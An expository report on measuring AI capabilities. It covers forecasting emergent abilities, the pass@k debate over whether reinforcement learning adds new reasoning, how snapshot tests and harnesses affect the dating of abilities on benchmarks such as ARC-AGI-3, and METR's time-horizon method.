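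The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. The math practice set had about 200 million tokens, enough to teach methods as well as format, so some of the smaller models may have acquired an ability they did not have before.

Because developers usually adapt a base model before using it, equal practice is the right baseline for comparing what they could build from two models, but not for describing what a particular model does without further adaptation.

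### Using practice to forecast a jump

If practice moves the point of emergence to weaker models, one can study those models and work backwards. Snell and colleagues used this to predict when an ability would appear in models that had seen only a few examples in the prompt. Their horizontal axis was pre-training loss, and their curve had the same shape as the one above, flat down to a loss E and then rising in a straight line. They assumed that with D fine-tuning examples, the bend comes at

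E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants estimated from the data. They fine-tuned many checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model called OpenLLaMA on different numbers of examples and fitted the formula to the scores. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

The researchers checked their forecasting method against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on four benchmarks. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss. To see how early the method worked, they removed the most advanced checkpoints and repeated the forecast. It still succeeded on MMLU using models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability, and on GSM8K with 3.9 times less. The factor was only about two on a test of common sense and a test of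 grammar.

A tolerance of 0.1 in loss can cover a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored at most 0.16%. They predicted emergence at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. On Llama 2's scaling curve, that lower loss corresponded to a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast because Meta had not trained such a model on the same text.

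Snell and colleagues say they do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up a change that further training would have produced. The same question arose with GSM8K, and the method works without an answer to it.

### The model before reinforcement learning

The same question has led to a larger dispute about reasoning models, which developers often train with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a math or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes responses like the successful ones more probable. This raises scores considerably. The natural baseline is the model before this training, but the result of the comparison depends on how many attempts each model gets.

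The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. To reduce noise, researchers usually generate n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers would include a correct one:

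1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers) / (ways to choose k of all n answers).

Which model does better can depend on k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test. After reinforcement learning, it has a 60% chance on four-fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
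| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of crossing on real tests. It compared models' scores on math, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

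They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, on 2,000 hard math problems and tested it on 821 others at several points during the training:

| Reinforcement learning | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The score for 256 attempts fell by 5.2 points in total, or about 43 problems, which is large enough to take seriously. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, one trained model solved 19, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning increases how often a model uses solutions it could already find, but adds no new ones.

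The evidence for the second part is weaker. A list of solved problems doesn't show whether two models solved them in the same way. Yue and colleagues tested this on only two problems, where they found that the trained model's solutions were about as probable under the base model as solutions the base model was likely to write itself. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve. So the limit they describe doesn't apply to every kind of further training.

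### Longer training and stricter marking

The ProRL team replied that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and stopped before the models could explore enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) reports that ProRL found new patterns of reasoning after longer training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. In the table above, pass@256 also fell with more steps, but that is weak evidence about longer training on a wider range of problems. Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step, so by step 450 the model had worked through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times.

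Wen and colleagues object to scoring attempts by the final answer alone. Base models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and hundreds of attempts give them many chances to do so. The researchers therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They called this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning. Another language model judged the reasoning several times for each solution, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

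Under ordinary pass@k, the 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with the version trained by reinforcement learning (RL). Under the stricter measure, it stayed behind on AIME 2024 and 2025 even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training cutoff. The difference was much smaller on two easier math tests, and the RL-trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

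They also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound. Sound solutions give the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A common training method called GRPO strengthens or weakens each response according to

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

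This averages +1.46 for sound solutions and −0.36 for unsound ones, so sound reasoning becomes more common even though nobody checked the reasoning. The argument fails if a shortcut reaches the right answer more often than sound reasoning does, which Wen and colleagues concede can happen.

The later paper *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer changes when the researchers cut its reasoning short, and whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to ensure that the reasoning affects the answer or that another model can reach the answer from it. A solution can therefore look sound to a judge even if the model's answer did not depend on it.

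Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading a 7-billion-parameter base model's solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 problems it had solved. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. This conflicts with Wen and colleagues' account, but the models were different and six problems are very few. An automatic judge could also underrate the base model. If it wrongly rejects some sound solutions, a model with only one sound solution in 1,000 attempts may get no credit for the problem, while a model with hundreds will still get credit. Wen and colleagues partly address this by also reporting results that accept a solution if any one of the judge's verdicts is favourable.

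Programming is a cleaner test because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of checks by luck, but the evidence there conflicts too. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing as in math, while Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment, AceReason-Nemotron, in which the trained model stayed ahead on a programming benchmark with up to 1,024 attempts.

### Tasks the base model never solves

Reinforcement learning has difficulty with problems that a model always fails. If every attempt at a problem earns a reward of 0, the average is also 0, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of 0. This often happens even when the model can sometimes solve the problem. With a success rate of 2% and eight attempts, all eight fail 85% of the time.

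Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a task that involves finding a path through a network. When the base model never succeeded, none of the more elaborate training methods they tried helped. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set, without changing the training method, eventually enabled the model to solve the hard version.

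*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar success on programming tasks that the base model failed in every sampled attempt. The researchers first rewarded programs for the share of checks they passed, which raised the rate of fully correct programs above zero but not above 1%. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. Almost nothing changed for about 450 steps. Then the model suddenly found the key strategy and went on to solve nearly all the problems.

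These are the strongest cases against the view that reinforcement learning only rearranges what a model can already do. A long run of failures doesn't prove that the base model's success rate was exactly zero. After 1,000 failures, a true rate of 0.3% would still be barely plausible. But a model that goes from no success in any feasible number of attempts to nearly complete success has gained a new ability by any practical standard. Both experiments, however, used narrow tasks with easier steps readily available, and many real problems have no such steps.

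### The dispute in 2026

Results from 2026 support parts of both positions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three math tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would have expected.

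They then tried a different procedure. They used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning to problems chosen for their difficulty. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the original models, so the models solved problems that had been out of reach at that number of attempts. But some of the gain may come from the teacher's solutions, since distillation had already raised the whole curve in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

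*Ring-Zero* (2026), which extended reinforcement learning to a trillion parameters, found two phases in early training. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while the score for a single attempt kept climbing. The first phase adds problems that the model can solve, and the second makes it more reliable on them. On this evidence, the result of comparing a trained model with its base model depends on how far training has gone. *Ring-Zero* describes the added abilities as "dormant" in the base model, but the rise in pass@1024 shows only that the base model had not solved those problems in 1,024 attempts.

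By mid-2026, the general claim that reinforcement learning cannot add abilities was no longer tenable. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that standard training on problems of mixed difficulty mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Whether training also adds new abilities seems to depend on whether the model gets a useful signal on the problems it fails, for example from partial credit or easier versions.

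### When more attempts stop being evidence

The argument that an ability was "already present" because the base model succeeds at least once in k attempts becomes weaker as k grows. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, but they reply that their values of k, such as 128 or 1,024, are computationally practical.

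On some tests, however, random guessing can often succeed within 1,024 attempts. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, and 1,024 guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. The chance level for pass@k rises with k, so it needs recalculating for each k. Yue and colleagues partly addressed guessing by removing the 12 AIME 2024 problems (out of 30) that their base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The two models' curves followed a similar pattern on the other 18.

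More attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A programmer with a good set of automatic checks can generate 100 programs and keep one that works, so a 2% success rate may be good enough. But a patient who receives 100 diagnoses, two of them correct, has no way to tell which to trust. Choosing the most common diagnosis wouldn't help if a wrong one came up more than twice. Yue and colleagues deliberately ignored this problem because they wanted to find the limits of what a model could produce, not how useful it was.

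Attempts also cost money. Training that raises a model's success rate from 2% to 50% cuts the average number of attempts needed for one success from 50 to two. For a short math problem, that may save a few cents. For a task like the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack, at $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt, 50 attempts would cost $150,000 to $250,000, and two would cost $6,000 to $10,000. An attacker who can afford only a few attempts would gain a new ability from that training, even if pass@100 had barely changed.

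## What does a test at one moment say about when a capability arrived?

Most published tests of AI models are snapshots of one version of a model, set up in one way and given one set of questions. Readers tend to take a failure as a sign that AI can't do the task yet, and a success as a sign that it has only just learned to.

A failed test shows only that one model didn't do the task in one set-up. Another model might have succeeded, and so might the same model with a better prompt or more tools. A success shows that the ability exists, but it may have existed for months before anyone tested for it. A first success therefore shows only that the ability arrived after the last informative failure and no later than the successful test. Doctors face the same problem when a patient's scan is clear in January and shows a tumour in June.

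### Two releases and a late paper

Suppose a company releases two models, two teams test them with the same 100 problems, and the pass mark is 50.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | The company releases Model A |
| 10 April 2025 | The first team tests Model A, which solves 4 problems |
| 1 September 2025 | The company releases Model B |
| 15 October 2025 | The second team tests Model B, which solves 71 problems |
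| 20 February 2026 | The first team's paper appears and concludes that AI cannot solve such problems |

According to the two tests, the ability arrived between 10 April and 15 October, an interval of 188 days. If the company didn't change Model B after releasing it, the ability was already available on 1 September, which shortens the interval to 144 days. Some checkpoint of Model B inside the company must have passed the mark even earlier.

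Someone who knows only the paper's publication date would conclude that the ability had not arrived by 20 February 2026. By then, the first team's result was 316 days old and Model B had been on sale for 172 days. A reader who sorted the two results by publication date might think AI had lost the ability.

The interval also depends on whether the question is about this company or AI in general. If a different company's model solved 60 of the problems in May, the ability arrived in May or earlier for AI in general, but still between April and September for this company.

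The April failure helps date the ability's arrival only if the test would have detected the ability in Model A. If Model A failed because the software cut off its answers, it may already have had the ability, so the interval has no known beginning.

When a model first succeeds at a test depends on the pass mark. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which describes a test of visual puzzles, notes that any score above zero means a model solved at least one puzzle, but it generally treats scores below 5% as noise. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, so it had solved at least one puzzle but was still below the 5% threshold.

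### Old models in new papers

Delays like the one in the example are common. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched a research database for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, screened 112,303 records, and found 18,574 that evaluated such models. It compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

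Across the 12,668 papers in this comparison, the median gap was 10.45 index points, about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. It was measured at the time of testing, so any publication delay adds to it.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the dates. In the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with an index score, the median gap was smaller, at 3.52 points. The estimated dates may be too late, which would exaggerate the gap, or researchers who record the date may also take more care to test recent models, which could make these 746 papers unusual.

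A model can be behind the frontier because it is old, or because the researchers chose a cheaper version when its developer already offered a stronger one. Gringras and Salahshoor count these separately, as temporal lag and tier lag. They also record which settings each paper reports. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclose whether reasoning was on or off.

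Several small handicaps can combine into a large one. If nine features of a set-up each leave a model with 90% of its performance, and their effects are independent, the model keeps 0.9⁹, or 39%. If each leaves it with 95%, it keeps 63%. In practice the effects are not independent, as the study acknowledges, and a strong feature can make up for a weak one.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that authors nevertheless draw conclusions about AI as a whole in 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). Their hypothetical example is a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis.

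They also warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not repeat any of the evaluations with newer models, which might have failed too. A finding about an old model can be accurate and can help to date an ability. In the example above, the first team's result is useful as the start of the interval if the paper gives the date and set-up of the test.

To make such details available, Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting model versions and the methods used to bring out their abilities. They want journals to enforce it, and funders to require it for grants and help pay for model access. If the checklist exposes a missing detail, researchers still need another test to find out whether that detail changed the result.

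### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

A result can also go out of date within weeks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of small turn-based games played on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. In March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and the worst scored 0.10%.

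The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model finishes it in a actions, the level's score is

score = (the smaller of h / a and 1.15)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

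To save money, the testers stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level. A finished level was therefore worth at least about 4%, so a model with a total of 0.5% can have finished at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted by importance. The March scores are good evidence that the models could not finish most levels within that limit, but they don't show what the models could have done with more actions.

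Scores rose quickly over the next eight months, and from September there were two official figures for the same model:

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, ARC Prize lists 100% for GPT-6.2. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that Astra achieved this score only with a special set-up. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard set-up.

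The two set-ups use different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. With the standard harness, a model has to write down anything it will need in later turns. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

Bigio and Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model. OpenAI had asked for these features in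 July.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use no settings specific to one provider, to keep comparisons between companies fair. That is a good reason to rank models on the standard harness. But it doesn't make a low score on that harness good evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if customers use the model with its memory intact. ARC Prize now reports both results.

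### Which rise, and which date?

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score of 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated. With the standard harness, the score rose 55 points in the eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8% gives a rise of 92 points, but those two figures come from different harnesses.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in the other direction. The adapted harness explains why Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7%, but not the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% under the standard harness. Separating the two effects fully would also require running GPT-5.6 Sol with the adapted harness on the same private games, because its 38.3% comes from the public games, which are easier.

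With a pass mark of 50% and the standard harness, OpenAI's models acquired the ability at some point in the 55 days between the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July and that of GPT-6 on 2 September. For models from any company, the interval is 40 days, because Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, also failed, scoring 30.2%.

Testing with a more elaborate harness gives an earlier date for the capability. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write a program that reproduced each game's rules, check it against the game so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. On this evidence, a July model was already well above the threshold.

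Part of the gain came from second attempts. Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. As with pass@k, the extra attempts could raise a score but not lower it.

The benchmark's designers also have a reason to distrust custom harnesses. In tests for *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The first result shows that the model could do more than its score of zero indicated. The second suggests that the harness supplied a strategy that suited only some games. A harness built by people who have studied similar games is a poor test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game without help.

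Even with a single harness, the setting for how much a model reasons can change the verdict. Here are ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A team that tested Astra only at medium effort with the standard harness would have recorded a failure in September. By November, the adapted harness left almost no room to measure improvement, because GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor had almost reached the maximum score on it. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 7.6 points over that model on the standard harness but could gain only 0.1 on the adapted one.

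A success by the best model is also little evidence of what other models can do. ARC Prize's results include a score of 2.55% for Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released on 5 November, two months after Astra. Yet much cheaper systems could do well with enough preparation. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition for a system that ran on one graphics card without internet access. It used a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs for each game. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single component. The result shows what the whole system could do by that date, and the underlying model may have scored far lower on its own.

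### Did GPT-4 get worse?

Comparing two snapshots of the same product can mislead too, even if the questions stay the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The March version was right about whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time, and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

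Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime. A model that couldn't tell primes from other numbers would therefore score 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "not prime". When Narayanan and Kapoor added non-prime numbers, they found that the March version usually guessed "prime" and the June version usually guessed "not prime", so the test had detected a change in the model's usual guess rather than the loss of an ability.

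The programming test had a similar flaw. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, which made the reply fail when the researchers ran it as a program. They did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such changes in behaviour can be a serious nuisance for people whose software relies on a model, but they saw no evidence that the model's capability had declined.

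Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the test to include equal numbers of primes and non-primes. Accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would get. They attribute this partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when prompted to. So the March version had some ability to answer these questions, at least with that prompt, and the criticism of the original test doesn't explain the whole decline. But the June result comes from one set-up, and a different prompt might have got the model to reason step by step again.

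### What repeated tests would add

Running the same test on every new release would show which two releases an ability arrived between. Testing the same release more often would not narrow that interval, though it could reveal changes the company had not announced.

Each round would need two kinds of test. A fixed set-up, with the same questions, prompt and scoring, lets testers compare versions. A separate attempt to get the best performance from each model, with whatever prompts and tools suit it, makes a failure more informative. Gringras and Salahshoor report that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that on some tasks, changing how testers brought out a model's abilities mattered much more than changing the model version.

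Methods for bringing out abilities also improve, so testers would have to retest older models to avoid mistaking those improvements for improvements in the models. Suppose that in November 2025 someone retests Model A from the first example with a better harness, and it solves 60 of the 100 problems. Anyone with that harness could have used the ability as soon as the company released Model A on 1 March. The April failure therefore no longer marks the start of the interval, and the rise from 4 to 71 partly reflects how badly the old set-up suited Model A.

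Fixed questions are useful only for a limited time, however, because they can end up in training data. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes a suspected case involving the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. A model that does better on familiar puzzles may not have become better at new ones. ARC-AGI-3 therefore keeps 110 of its 135 games private, but half of those are for testing models through companies' servers, which carries a small risk of a leak.

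Cost is another obstacle. Testing GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with both harnesses cost about $360,000, judging by ARC Prize's figures for the individual runs. Most academic teams couldn't afford to repeat these tests for every release, and again for older models whenever a better harness appeared. Even if they could, outsiders would learn only which release first had an ability. To find out when it arrived during training, the developer would have to run the same tests on its own checkpoints.

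## Do human task times give a stable measure of when AI reaches a level?

A score of 60% on one benchmark doesn't mean the same as 60% on another, and a benchmark stops distinguishing good models once they all score near 100%. METR, which tests AI models, tries to avoid these problems by measuring AI ability in human working time. METR expects an AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The AI usually works several times faster than the person.

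### How METR calculates a horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the 228 tasks METR had been using since the start of the year: 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, five research-engineering projects, and 66 small software actions that take less than a minute. Several professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

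The AI then attempts each task, normally six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to these results that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t).

METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit each AI's results. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success, p / (1 − p), by e^(−β).

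When a model has a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length, it usually succeeds consistently on some of them and fails consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were all successes or all failures. If attempts were independent and depended only on task length, the figure would be about 60%. Retrying therefore helps less than the 50% success rate might suggest.

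### Two dates from one curve

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 makes the left-hand side ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.386, so

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/β).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.5 times the second, which implies a β of about 0.56. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed on about 26% of eight-hour tasks.

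The choice between the two horizons makes a large difference to when AI can do "day-long tasks", and so does the meaning of "day". Suppose that both horizons double every four months from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025:

| Length of a day-long task | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours of work | March 2026 | January 2027 |
| 24 hours of work | September 2026 | July 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are 16 months apart, although they all come from one curve and one growth rate.

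The 80% horizon is also less reliable than the 50% one. METR (2026) explains that a curve with two adjustable numbers can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. If an AI gets better at very long tasks, the curve may flatten, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the AI has not got worse at anything. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

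### When the hard tasks run out

In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast looked too low within weeks. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

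The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends are nearly 15 months of progress apart. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To find the level at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks both easier and harder than that level, and it had few harder ones.

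A simplified calculation shows how much one task can change the estimate. Suppose METR estimates an AI's horizon from only five 16-hour tasks, and the AI's β is 0.56. The estimate is about 10 hours if the AI solves two tasks, 26 hours if it solves three, and 88 hours if it solves four. METR's real estimates are steadier because they also use shorter tasks, but they then depend on the curve keeping its shape where there are few results to check it.

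METR's task set contained five tasks of 16 hours or longer when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model with a horizon above that length, The Decoder reported. METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's (2026) note on modelling assumptions describes a correction to the fitting procedure that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less.

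By June, METR could no longer find an upper limit for the abilities of the best model, Claude Mythos 5, even with 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). METR judged the results consistent with a model roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic. But the results are also consistent with faster progress, because the model might be able to do much longer tasks than any in the test.

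Cotra doubts that time horizons will still work as a concept for tasks that take weeks. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide because each step depends on the last, but a project that takes one person several months can usually be divided into smaller tasks that different people could do in parallel. METR already excludes the most obvious cases, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. But if most long projects can be divided, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any length, and its horizon would no longer describe a limit on the projects it can work on. Cotra thinks dividing projects probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would take instead.

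### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR released a new version of its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new version added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

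A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year. METR's original analysis in 2025 found a doubling time of seven months for models released since 2019, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. Later analyses of more recent models found a doubling time of about four months. The growth rate depends on the period, so anyone who quotes a doubling time should say which models it covers.

The new figure also allows a rough check on Cotra's forecasts. The 80th percentile of the January forecast was about 40 hours, or one working week. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and a model that stayed on trend until the end of December would reach about 85 hours. The January forecast was therefore too cautious, but the revised one may turn out slightly too high.

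Models did worse on work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR still saw progress on test design, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Whether AI has reached the required level at test design therefore depends on whether the standard is METR's bar or a design that its staff would find useful.

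### Ten times longer, but how much harder?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a curve, f(log₂ t), that never falls but can rise faster in some places than in others. All the AIs share this curve, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

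The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 20 minutes was therefore not much harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Steady improvement in an AI's ability can look like a surge followed by a slowdown if difficulty doesn't rise evenly with human task time. Suppose an AI's ability rises by one unit every four months. Each doubling of human time normally adds one unit of difficulty, but between 2 and 30 minutes it adds only 0.2. The AI's horizon would then grow from 2 to 30 minutes in about three months, but growing by the same factor again, from 30 minutes to seven and a half hours, would take nearly 16 months.

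The flexible curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Horizon estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the period around GPT-4, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates.

METR's overall trend held up well. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into minutes. After they stretched and shifted this scale to match METR's, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its figures in minutes are wrong. But the approximate straight line comes from tasks of up to about 30 hours. Difficulty could rise faster or slower with length among tasks that take weeks, which would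 change the growth rate measured in human time.

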